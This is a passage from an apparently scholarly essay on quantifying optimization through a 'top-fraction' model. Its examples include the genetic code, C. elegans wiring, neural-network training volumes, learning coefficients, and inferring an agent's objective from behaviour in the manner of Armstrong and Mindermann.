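Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026), in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, add a second objective, which is that a code should give more codons to the amino acids that proteins use most. They compared the codes of 28 species with 28 million random codes. The standard code did very well on robustness and, for human proteins, was also about three standard deviations better than average at matching demand. The two scores were almost unrelated among random codes, so the match is not simply a by-product of robustness. The code itself could still have partly caused the match, because amino acids with more codons arise more often by mutation. Seo and colleagues measured demand from the proteins in cells for 13 species, which avoids a circular calculation but does not remove this influence.

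Seo and colleagues also asked whether changing a single codon could make the code more robust. None of the 1,159 possible changes does so if the harm of an error is proportional to the difference in polar requirement and the most common third-base errors get a weight above 4.2. They consider weights of about 5 to 8 realistic. With squared differences, the weight would have to exceed 214, which they treat as a reason to prefer plain differences. This reasoning is partly circular, since it favours a cost function because the code is locally optimal for it. Even if plain differences are the right choice, swapping whole blocks might still improve the code.

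All these studies assume that the cost function reflects real damage. Miyachi and Ichihashi (2026), in *Experimental verification of the error minimization theory using non-standard genetic codes*, tested this in a cell-free system. They built ten altered codes by giving three amino acids new codons, then used each code to make three proteins from genes with few or many random mutations. Extra mutations reduced the proteins' activity by similar amounts under all the codes, whatever their theoretical cost. However, for polar requirement, the codes covered only 18 percent of the range of costs among random codes, and for two other properties they covered between 38 and 51 percent. The experiment also tested mutations in genes instead of misreading, and it could not measure effects on a whole organism. It therefore doesn't refute the idea that the standard code is robust, but a code that ranks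 one in a million for theoretical cost may not have the same rank for fitness.

### Wiring in the worm

The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, many in clusters called ganglia. *Component Placement Optimization in the Brain* (Cherniak, 1994) compared all 11! = 39,916,800 ways to arrange 11 of these clusters along the body. The actual order needs the least wiring, so it has the maximum of 25.3 bits of optimization, and an exact-optimum model describes it well.

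In *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections in Neural Systems*, Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006) rearranged individual neurons and found a layout with 48 percent less wiring. In the macaque, rearranging 95 cortical areas reduced wiring by 32 percent.

The two results for the worm are compatible because they consider different sets of arrangements. The order of its 11 clusters can be the best of 40 million even if many of the roughly 10⁶¹⁴ arrangements of its 300 individual neurons are better than the actual one. A claim that a system is optimal has to specify which parts can be rearranged.

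Kaiser and Hilgetag suggest that nervous systems also keep the number of steps between neurons low. When they replaced the real networks with ones that had only the shortest possible connections, signals had to pass through more neurons. This could explain why the worm has long connections, but not why its neurons are where they are, because moving a neuron without changing its connections leaves the number of steps the same. The extra 48 percent needs another explanation, such as sensory neurons having to be near the part of the body they serve.

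*Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems* (Młynarski et al., 2021) estimates the degree of optimization from data instead of assuming it. It assigns the possible settings of a neural system prior probabilities from a Boltzmann distribution over utility, with β as the degree of optimization. This approach suits recordings from many neurons when utility has a natural scale, such as the amount of information a neuron transmits. The worm's ganglia provide only a single order, and ranking that order among the alternatives requires fewer assumptions.

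### Objections to explaining traits by optimization

In a 1979 essay, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized colleagues who explained each trait as the best solution to some problem. They compared traits to spandrels, the curved triangles between the arches of St Mark's in Venice. Spandrels are there because arches leave gaps, but these are so finely decorated that they may look like the purpose of the building. Holme (2025), in *The eureka fallacy of optimization*, draws two complaints from the essay: traits often stop improving once they are good enough, and they often arise for reasons unrelated to their present use.

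The top-fraction model answers the first complaint but not the second, since it doesn't require a trait to be the best possible, but a by-product can rank as high as a trait that selection favoured directly, and rank alone can't distinguish them. Holme argues that anyone who explains something by optimization has to show that optimization took place, and finding an objective for which a trait ranks highly doesn't show this.

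Some of the genetic code's robustness may be such a by-product. One hypothesis is that early organisms made new amino acids from old ones, and the new ones took over some of the old ones' codons. Related amino acids tend to be chemically similar, so the code would have become more robust without selection for robustness. Novozhilov and colleagues cite work suggesting that this process alone could not have made the code as robust as it is. *Horizontal transfer of code fragments between protocells* (2018) simulates primitive cells that exchange pieces of their codes, and the most robust of the resulting complete codes are about as robust as the standard code. If we used the simulated complete codes as the base distribution, the standard code would probably have far fewer than 20 bits of optimization.

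## Do trained neural networks look like draws from a top fraction?

We know both the objective and the base distribution for a neural network, whereas biologists have to argue about both for the genetic code. A network turns an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Before training, a programmer sets the weights at random from a known distribution, which can serve as γ. The objective is the *loss*, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of training examples. Training lowers the loss by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. We can also train the same network a million times and compare the results.

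Training usually stops short of the minimum loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from only a few examples, which makes the steps noisy. According to *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025), when the step size is fixed, the weights settle into a distribution near a minimum without reaching it, like a physical system at a temperature that rises with the step size. The top-fraction model describes such a network as a random draw from the sets of weights with low loss.

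### Guess and check

For very small tasks, we can draw from this model directly. *Guess and check* draws random weights until a network fits all the training examples. This is satisficing, so q is the share of γ that fits the examples.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, compared guess and check with SGD on tasks with few training examples, and the resulting networks did about equally well on new examples. Their *volume hypothesis* is that, among the weights that fit the training examples, those that also work on new examples take up much more volume than those that don't. If this is right, almost any method that fits the training examples will find a good network, and gradient descent is mainly a faster way to find one.

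Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. They trained 2,000 small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 images. With starting weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD classified 83.6 percent of new images correctly and guess and check 82.8 percent. But weights that large make the loss tiny once the network classifies every training image correctly, so training almost stops. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent. Guess and check did not improve, because the scale of the weights in these networks doesn't affect how they classify images.

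Peleg and Hein also compared the guessed networks with SGD networks after a single pass through the images, when the two groups had similar losses (rescaled to make networks comparable). The SGD networks still did better on new images, so their advantage didn't come only from SGD continuing to lower the loss after it had fitted the images, which would put them in a smaller top fraction than the guessed ones. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images, accuracy on new images rose in almost every case. With so few images, then, a trained network is not a typical member of its top set.

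### More training data

Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the number of labels grows. Coin-toss guesses get 16 binary labels all correct once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues avoided the guessing by using a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers. They trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even, and recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible labellings, the same few tens accounted for 90 percent of the probability in both a million SGD runs and a million draws from the Gaussian process. The two methods' probabilities for these labellings typically differed by less than a factor of ten. On average, SGD mislabelled 1.88 percent of the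 test images and the Gaussian process mislabelled 1.61 percent.

This is the best evidence for the top-fraction model of training, but it is fairly coarse. Two networks that agree on 100 images may disagree on many others, and real networks have finite width. Mingard and colleagues stopped most runs as soon as the network fitted the training set. This probably matters little, since they found similar agreement with another training method that ran for 64 more passes through the data.

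The larger difference from the 16-image experiments may be the amount of data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested this on networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. The basic network has 75,958 weights, so there are 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ versions of it. To estimate how many versions have each combination of training and test accuracy, a program moves among them by flipping a few weights at a time, and becomes less likely to return to a combination the more often it has visited it. The more this probability has to be reduced for a combination, the more common that combination is. The table gives the percentage of new images classified correctly by the most common kind of network that fits all the training images, and by networks trained by gradient descent.

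| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The gap shrinks from about 30 points to 13.5 for digits and from 27 to 9 for clothing, but the trend has exceptions. For a deeper network on the digits, for example, the gap grows from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images.

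With still more data, the gap can reverse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* that typical low-loss networks generally outperform those that SGD reaches, especially when the networks are narrow. A trained network can also match typical networks in accuracy and still differ from them in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned the same arithmetic tasks and then had to memorize some noisy data. Typical low-loss networks kept about 95 percent accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, fell to about 75 percent.

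There are also proofs on both sides. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers data that a small network of width w and depth d can explain. A larger network of width W and depth D can reproduce the small one in many ways, which together take up a large volume. The paper proves that a random large network that fits n examples is therefore wrong on at most about wdWD/n of new inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound gets worse as the large network gets wider. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) shows that width can in fact hurt generalization in a simpler kind of model, which has to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements. As the model gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than chance, although gradient descent still works. As the model gets deeper, guess and check becomes perfect.

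### Random changes to a trained network

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, applied a top-fraction rule to pretrained language models. They made 5,000 copies of a model, made small random changes to all the weights in each copy, kept the 50 copies that did best on a new task, and combined their answers by vote. Keeping the top 1 percent is only 6.6 bits of optimization, but the method raised one model's accuracy on questions about photographs from 56.6 to 69.0 percent. In most of their tests, it matched or beat standard ways of training a model further with the same amount of computation.

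The comparison favours the random method somewhat, because it had 50 votes per question while some of the competing models gave a single answer. Part of the improvement was also superficial, since on a set of school mathematics problems 19.0 percentage points came from putting answers in the expected format and 12.3 from getting more of them right.

The same method achieved almost nothing when it started from untrained weights. Weights that do better on a new task are common near a well-trained model but extremely rare under the initialization distribution. A few bits of selection among weights near a trained model can therefore produce a network that would take an enormous number of bits to select from the initialization distribution.

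### How much room does one network take up?

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how likely a random draw from γ is to land near a particular trained network, a probability they call the network's *local volume*. To estimate it, they choose a random direction and change the weights along it until the outputs differ from the originals by more than a set amount, usually an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats. They record the distance r and repeat for many directions.

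In n dimensions, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. With a million weights, a direction that is 0.1 percent longer than the others counts more than 10⁴⁰⁰ times as much, so a few rare directions determine the result. Random sampling almost always misses them, which makes the estimate millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample more often from directions in which the outputs change slowly, and correct for the uneven sampling. To find these directions in large networks, they use records that the training program already keeps. They also weight each part of the region by its probability under γ, because some changes to the weights have no effect on the outputs, which can make the unweighted volume infinite.

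Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, has an estimated local volume of one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits.

We can also read this figure as a description length. To send the network to a colleague, we don't need to send the exact weights, because any network in the region will do. Specifying the region takes about 1.2 billion bits, which form the first part of a two-part code. The second part encodes the training data using the network. A network that tolerates larger changes to its weights needs fewer digits per weight, so its description is shorter.

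For Pythia 31M, the description takes about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that a common file format uses. The volume may still be an underestimate. Training may also have moved many weights to values that are rare under γ, and a code based on γ assigns long codewords to rare values.

Relative sizes are probably more reliable. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to fit its training images while doing badly on a separate set. This "poisoned" network had a smaller local volume than an ordinary one, as we would expect if its behaviour takes more bits to describe. Local volume also generally shrank as the networks learned more during training.

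The 1.2 billion bits measure local volume, not optimization for the loss. Local volume includes only networks that behave like the original and that we can reach from it in a straight line without a large change in behaviour along the way. The share q includes every network with a loss at least as low. For example, reordering the 1,000 units of a hidden layer, together with their connections, gives 1,000! ≈ 2⁸⁵²⁹ copies with the same outputs, nearly all of them outside the local region. Other networks have the same loss but make different mistakes. So q is larger than the local volume, possibly by a huge factor. In the top-fraction code, we can use local volume to estimate roughly how many bits the network takes without an objective, but not how many the objective saves.

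Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that the region around an individual network may have a small volume, but training can still be likely to end in such a region if there are many similar ones. For handwritten digits and small photographs, they also took networks trained on a large dataset and measured their volumes using the loss on a small part of it. These networks fitted the small part and did well on new images, but they took up much less volume than networks trained on the small part alone. This would explain why training on little data doesn't find them.

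### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how quickly the volume shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a trained network whose loss is less than ε above the network's own. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

apart from a possible factor that depends on log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. If γ is uniform and we measure volume as a share of γ, the number of bits is

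log₂(1/V(ε)) ≈ λ log₂(1/ε) − log₂ c.

Every time we halve the permitted excess loss, we add λ bits.

Suppose the loss is w², with a single weight w between −1 and 1. The loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, which is a share √ε of the range, so λ = 1/2. If there are N weights and the loss is the sum of their squares, λ = N/2. But if there are two weights and the loss is (w₁w₂)², λ is still 1/2, because when one weight is near zero, the other can be almost anything. With ε = 10⁻⁶, about 0.8 percent of all pairs have a loss below ε, so picking one takes 7 bits of selection. With a loss of w₁² + w₂², it would take 20 bits. Networks multiply weights from successive layers, so their weights have a lot of this freedom to vary while the loss stays low.

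*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, treats λ as a measure of a network's effective complexity, which can differ between networks with similar training losses. To estimate it, researchers let the weights vary at random around their trained values and measure how much the loss rises. The formula in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) is

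λ̂ = nβ × (average loss − loss of the trained network),

where n is the number of examples and the average is over a Boltzmann distribution that stays close to the trained weights. If nβ is 10,000 and the loss rises by 0.1 on average, the estimate is 1,000. For such a network, reducing the excess loss from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 1,000 × log₂(100) ≈ 6,640 bits.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that researchers have applied λ and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. It also warns that the estimator had no reference for how far the weights may move during the measurement.

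Scherlis and Belrose measured a similar exponent for Pythia 31M by varying how much the outputs could differ. The exponent was about half the number of weights, so each halving of the permitted difference shrank the local volume by about 15 million bits. Half the number of weights is the largest value λ could have, and estimates based on the loss are lower in practice. They suspect that their exponent is higher because they compared outputs instead of losses, or because their γ limits how far the weights can move in directions that don't matter.

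The exponent λ measures only how fast the bits accumulate near one network. We can't calculate the total number of bits from λ alone, because the constant c can also differ greatly between networks and the formula holds only for small ε.

### Volume and the path of training

Even if we knew the volumes perfectly, we could not tell exactly where training ends. Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably does not sample weights in proportion to γ and how well they fit the data. Gradient descent corrects the weights much faster in directions where the loss rises steeply, and the noise in SGD is also stronger in those directions. Where training ends within a low-loss region therefore depends on the training method as well as the loss. They find it more reasonable to expect the chance of ending in a given region to be proportional to the share of γ around it.

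Training settings, called *hyperparameters*, also matter. Mingard and colleagues found that the optimizer and the number of examples per step slightly changed how often each labelling appeared. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, the starting weights alone made a difference of almost 13 percentage points.

### What the network pursues

Training loss depends only on what a network does with its training examples. Suppose we train a network to plan van routes, and the fastest route in every example is also the shortest. A network that looks for the fastest route and one that looks for the shortest have the same training loss, so both are in the top set. They will choose different routes in a city where a motorway makes a longer route faster. The poisoned classifier is a real case in which low training loss hides a difference in behaviour, although Scherlis and Belrose produced it on purpose.

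If training drew at random from the top set, the chance of getting each kind of network would equal its share of the volume. According to *Patterning* (2026), λ determines which of several solutions with equal loss Bayesian learning favours. Suppose λ is 100 for networks that minimize distance and 110 for those that minimize time, with the same constant c. At ε = 0.01, the first kind takes up 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ times as much volume, so we would almost certainly get a network that minimizes distance, even if we wanted one that minimizes time. But trained networks are only roughly like random draws, so we can't be as sure about an actual network.

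A network with a low loss may also have no goal at all. A digit classifier's weights can be highly optimized for the loss, but the classifier doesn't pursue anything. In a top-fraction model of training, the state is the set of weights and the objective is the loss. To find out what the network pursues, if anything, we have to treat its behaviour as the state, use a different base distribution, and look for an objective that ranks behaviours.

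## Can the objective be recovered from a partly optimized system?

A finished system usually ranks highly by several objectives at once. If two of them use the same base distribution and take equally many bits to state q, the one that gives the shorter top-fraction description is the one with the lower value of

K(f) − log₂(1/q).

Suppose a sales representative's tour of 20 cities is in the top 2⁻²⁰ of possible tours for short distance and the top 2⁻²⁶ for avoiding hills. The distance objective takes 10 bits to state. The hill objective takes 18, because it has to specify how much more a steep climb counts than a gentle one. Distance scores 10 − 20 = −10 and hill avoidance scores 18 − 26 = −8. Distance has the better, lower score by two bits because the tour's six-bit advantage on hill avoidance is smaller than the eight extra bits needed to state that objective.

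If each objective has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K(f)), a lead of two bits makes distance only four times as probable as hills. If 20 objectives scored −8, distance would still give the shortest description, but its probability would be 4/24, or about 17 percent.

### Objectives that mostly agree

Rival objectives are often closely related, as time and distance are. Suppose the scores on two objectives f and g follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9 over the base distribution. A system exactly at the 2⁻²⁰ cut for f is 4.76 standard deviations above the average on f. It is typically 0.9 × 4.76 = 4.29 standard deviations above the average on g, which puts it in about the top 2⁻¹⁷. The last column of the table gives the chance that the system ranks higher on g than on f.

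| Bits of optimization for f | Typical bits for g | Gap | Chance that g ranks the system higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 33% |
| 10 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 20 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 14% |
| 40 | 33.1 | 6.9 | 5% |

At the 2⁻⁵ cut, the gap of about half a bit favours f by odds of only 1.5 to 1. If g takes even one bit less to state, it will usually give the shorter description, although the system was optimized for f. At the 2⁻²⁰ cut, f can take up to about three bits more to state than g and still give the shorter description.

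The gap between the bits f gets and the bits g gets grows because the number of bits rises roughly with the square of the distance from the average. With a correlation of 0.9, g therefore gets about 0.9² = 81 percent of f's bits far from the average. With a correlation of 0.99, it gets about 98 percent, and the gap is only a third of a bit even at the 2⁻²⁰ cut.

The bell curve describes the very best states poorly, and simple objectives may share the same optimum. So although more optimization separates f from g at first, it may stop doing so near the optimum.

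MacDermott and colleagues distinguish which goal a system pursues from how far it pursues one. When a system is only weakly optimized, we can answer the second question much better than the first. If f and g both save many bits over a long series of tours, we can be confident that something like f or g shaped the tours, even while the difference in bits saved is too small to tell us which.

### What several systems add

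If the representative's next tour has the same ranks as the first, distance scores 10 − 40 = −30 and hills score 18 − 52 = −34. Hills now have the better score by four bits. Each tour increases the number of bits we subtract, but we state the objective only once, so its length hardly matters after enough tours.

Observing several systems also shows how much their ranks vary. Suppose we draw ten tours, each through a different set of cities, from the top 2⁻⁵ for f. A top-fraction model for f saves five bits on each tour, or 50 in total. The tours' ranks vary more on g, and the worst of the ten is typically just inside the top 10 percent. A single q for g has to include that tour, so it saves only about 3.3 bits on each, or 33 in total. The difference of 17 bits corresponds to odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in favour of f, although each tour on its own favours f by less than one bit on average.

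This works only if the systems arose independently. We learn no more about the objective from ten copies of one tour than from the original. Likewise, nearly all organisms inherited the same genetic code, so millions of species amount to roughly one observation of it.

It also helps to choose circumstances in which the objectives disagree. If the correlation between f and g is 0.5, a single system at the 2⁻⁵ cut typically gives a gap of 2.5 bits, about four times the gap at a correlation of 0.9. To tell a network that looks for the fastest route from one that looks for the shortest, a few tests in a city where the shortest route is slow would be more useful than a thousand in cities where the two routes coincide.

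### Changing the base distribution

All these figures depend on γ, and a different γ can reverse the result. Suppose a representative who cared about neither distance nor hills would still finish one region before starting the next, out of habit. Such tours tend to be short, so if γ is restricted to them, the original tour may be in only the top 2⁻¹⁰ by distance but still in the top 2⁻²¹ for avoiding hills. Distance then scores 10 − 10 = 0 and avoiding hills scores 18 − 21 = −3, so avoiding hills is the preferred objective because its score is lower.

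We can also change q by changing what counts as part of the state. Suppose we include 30 switches in the representative's car, all off. If the objective ignores them, q does not change. But the objective "a short distance with all switches off" takes only a few more bits to state, and the tour is in the top 2⁻⁵⁰ for it. With more switches, we could make q as small as we like.

A reader of Flint's definition of an optimizing system raised the same objection. We can give any system extra variables that it always resets to zero. This makes its basin of attraction as large as we want without enlarging the set of target states, so the system looks like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer.

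The switches do less harm when we compare rival objectives, because "avoiding hills with all switches off" gains the same 30 bits and distance keeps its lead of two bits. They cause trouble when we ask whether the tour was optimized at all. The switches follow a real pattern, so mentioning it shortens the description, but that saving has nothing to do with the tour. We can avoid this confusion by stating the switch pattern separately, which leaves distance with its own saving of four bits (20 bits of optimization minus 16 for the objective and q).

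Changing the grain, or how finely we divide the states, can affect rival objectives unequally. Suppose we also record which lane the representative used at every junction. Longer tours pass more junctions, so they have more versions. If a typical tour has 1,000 times as many versions as a short one, and we count every version equally, short tours become about 1,000 times rarer. The representative's tour then gains about ten bits for distance, but it may gain far fewer for avoiding hills.

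### Which base distribution should we use?

A uniform distribution is the easiest to compute, but it depends on how finely the options are divided and on the units used to measure them. Suppose a car can travel at any speed from 20 to 80 kilometres per hour, and it travels at 65. If speed is uniformly distributed, 25 percent of the distribution is at least as fast, which is 2 bits. If time per kilometre is uniformly distributed instead, only 7.7 percent is at least as fast, which is 3.7 bits.

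A distribution that gives simple states more weight works better for the switches. "All off" is a simple setting, so it is already fairly probable, and adding more switches barely changes q. The disadvantage, which Kosoy's measure shares, is that simple optima are assigned hardly any bits, no matter how hard they were to find.

The third candidate is whatever the process would have produced without selection. It solves the problem of the switches, because a process that always leaves them off already gives that setting a probability of nearly 1. It also solves the problem of grain, because splitting a state into several versions divides its probability among them without changing the total.

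The distribution that the process would produce without selection seems to be the best baseline for finding out what selection added, but using it requires us to know the process. We know the starting distribution for a neural network, but biologists still argue about the one for the genetic code. For a human driver, it isn't clear what "without selection" means, since a person with no aims would not drive anywhere.

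### Should γ cost bits too?

One reply to all this freedom is that we should count the bits it takes to describe γ. Somebody who tailors γ to one tour would then have to pay for doing so. The total length becomes

K(γ) + K(f) + ℓ(q) + log₂(1/γ(x)) − log₂(1/q).

This removes one way of cheating, which is to choose a γ that makes every tour in the top set 1,000 times rarer and so appear to gain ten bits of optimization. The last two terms depend only on γ(x)/q. Since γ(x) and q both become 1,000 times smaller, the sum of those terms doesn't change. The total can only get longer, because the new γ takes more bits to describe. The apparent gain comes entirely from lengthening the description that doesn't use an objective.

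Even with this reply, we cannot tell which part of the description belongs to γ and which to the objective. With a uniform γ, describing the original tour takes 10 bits for distance, 6 for q and 35.8 to pick out the tour, or 51.8 in total. If γ is instead uniform over the top 2⁻²⁰ of tours by distance, and there is no objective, γ takes 16 more bits to describe and picking out the tour again takes 35.8, so the total is the same. But the tour has 20 bits of optimization under the first description and none under the second, because the representative now produces short tours by default.

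The descriptions are equally long, so we can't use compression to determine which is right. We would need other evidence, such as how the representative drives when distance doesn't matter.

### Can simplicity separate goals from flaws?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raise a similar problem about separating what an agent wants from how well it pursues it. They model an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. If the agent's policy is π, any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π explains its behaviour perfectly.

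Every reward function can be paired with a planner that turns it into π, so we can't infer anything about R from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from Everitt's work on corrupted rewards to an assistant that tries to serve an agent whose R it doesn't know. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its result falls short of the best possible by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

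Normally we would deal with this by preferring the simplest explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs that are almost as simple as any explanation can be. Applied to the driver who missed house 4 on the ten-house street, they are:

- The driver wants nothing, and the planner produces this route whatever the reward is.
- The driver wants to make exactly these choices, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
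- The driver wants to avoid exactly these choices, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any planner and reward that together explain π also give us a way to compute π, by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of π plus a few short instructions, so its complexity is within a constant number of bits of the minimum.

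A fourth pair, which reverses both the reward and the planner, is also a problem. Suppose the driver really wants to be quick and is sometimes forgetful. In the reversed pair, the driver wants to be slow but is bad at it in exactly the way that makes most routes quick. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the reversed pair is about as complex as the original.

Counting the programs' running time doesn't help much, because the degenerate pairs can run almost as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help much either. The pair in which the driver wants nothing has the simplest possible reward function, and the other two degenerate pairs have very simple planners.

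### Is the true pair really more complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Such a pair has to specify how biased a person is in every situation. In one experiment, for example, people offered different amounts for goods after thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so behaviour alone may not determine how biased a person is.

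They call this part a conjecture, and it is the weakest step. A reasonable pair may well be complex, but human behaviour is complex too. Perhaps the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour represents what the person wants and then applies the person's biases. If so, the degenerate pairs would also have to contain that program and would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and we can construct degenerate pairs there too, such as empty initial conditions with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

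The comparison is helpful, but physicists often need only correct predictions, and every pair of planner and reward that fits π predicts the same behaviour. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* points out that we look for somebody's preferences in order to satisfy them, rather than to predict what the person will do. To satisfy them, we have to separate the reward from the planner. Physicists need a similar division when they ask what would have happened under different initial conditions, so their case is not entirely different.

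Even if the reasonable pair is the simplest, the difference in simplicity may be too small to be useful. Reversing both parts adds only a few bits, and the exact number depends on the programming language. A difference that small can't support a conclusion as important as whether a person wants something or its opposite.

What people say about themselves might also help. Somebody who says "I should be exercising instead of watching television" seems to reveal a flaw as well as a preference. But speech is also behaviour, so the degenerate pairs explain the remark too. To use it as evidence, we have to assume that people are often sincere and know something about their own aims. This is very plausible, but it is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, which we bring to the observations and cannot derive from them.

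### Fixing the planner

The top-fraction model makes such an assumption by treating the planner as a quantilizer, which leaves only the objective and q to infer. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem similarly, by assuming a planner that chooses the best action except for occasional random mistakes.

Stipulating a quantilizer rules out planners that ignore the reward or prefer the worst actions, and it also rules out the reversed pair. A tour among the shortest 2⁻²⁰ of all tours ranks near the bottom if longer is better, so "long distance" would save practically nothing. We would misdescribe a driver who wanted long tours and was terrible at finding them, but we have decided in advance to ignore that possibility.

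An objective that only the observed choices satisfy is harder to exclude. Specifying the representative's tour by its position in a list of all tours takes 55.8 bits, which cancels the objective's 55.8 bits of optimization. But the objective can instead be stated with the shorter description of the tour, which refers to distance and takes 51.8 bits. It then scores 51.8 − 55.8 = −4, plus a few bits for the extra instructions, compared with −10 for distance.

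Distance scores better by a little over six bits, and further tours do not increase this lead. For n tours with the same rank, distance scores 10 − 20n. The contrived objective can describe each tour by way of distance, so it scores 16 − 20n plus the same few bits. A weaker form of Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore holds even when the planner is fixed, because no amount of past behaviour makes the degenerate objective much worse than the natural one.

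We need another assumption to exclude the contrived objective more firmly. We could accept only objectives from a list written before we saw the tours, or follow Kosoy in requiring the behaviour to be much more complex than the goal. We could also choose the shortest objective among descriptions of nearly equal length. This favours distance by more than 40 bits for a single tour, and the margin grows with each further tour. The contrived objective is also useless for prediction because it has to change every time the representative completes another tour.

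Even from an unlimited number of tours, an observer can learn only which tours are in the top set of a quantilizer with a fixed q. Any two objectives with the same top set fit the data equally well, even if they rank the tours inside or outside that set differently. If q varies from week to week, the observer can learn more of the representative's ranking from how often each tour appears.

### Systematic errors look like preferences

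Unlike a quantilizer's flaws, which are random, people's errors often follow a pattern. When they do, an objective inferred with the top-fraction model tends to include that pattern.

Suppose the representative wants to save time but wrongly believes that the motorway is always jammed. Each week's tour is in the top 2⁻¹⁰ for travel time, an objective that takes 10 bits to describe. It is also in the top 2⁻¹⁴ for "travel time, but avoid the motorway", which takes 16 bits. After one week, travel time scores 0 and the longer objective scores 2, so we correctly infer that the representative wants to save time. After four weeks, the scores are −30 and −40. The odds now favour the longer objective by about 1,000 to 1, so we wrongly infer that the representative dislikes motorways.

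More data makes this error worse, though it would help if the flaws were random. The Boltzmann model has the same weakness. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, inference that treats mistakes as noise goes wrong when suboptimal actions are repeated.

We could include the error in the planner. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman infer people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. In the motorway example, the planner would contain a false belief, and the objective would again be travel time. But this description takes about as many bits as the one in which the representative dislikes motorways, and it predicts the same tours. If the radio reports that the motorway is clear and the representative then takes it, a false belief is the better explanation. If the representative still avoids it, we can't tell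 whether the reason is dislike of motorways or distrust of the radio.

Even if we know an agent's bias exactly, we may not be able to tell what it would choose without the bias. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies agents that discount the future inconsistently, including those that are too impatient about short delays. It proves that their behaviour can leave the reward function too ambiguous to work out what they would do if they discounted consistently.

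Evidence from inside a system can sometimes show which objective it has. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her hand, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both explain her call.

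If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if the estimate was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if the estimate was below one half. But we could infer what Alice wants from the code only if the variable that seems to hold her chance of winning really represents it. A programmer may have labelled that variable, but in a brain we would first have to work out what each signal represents.
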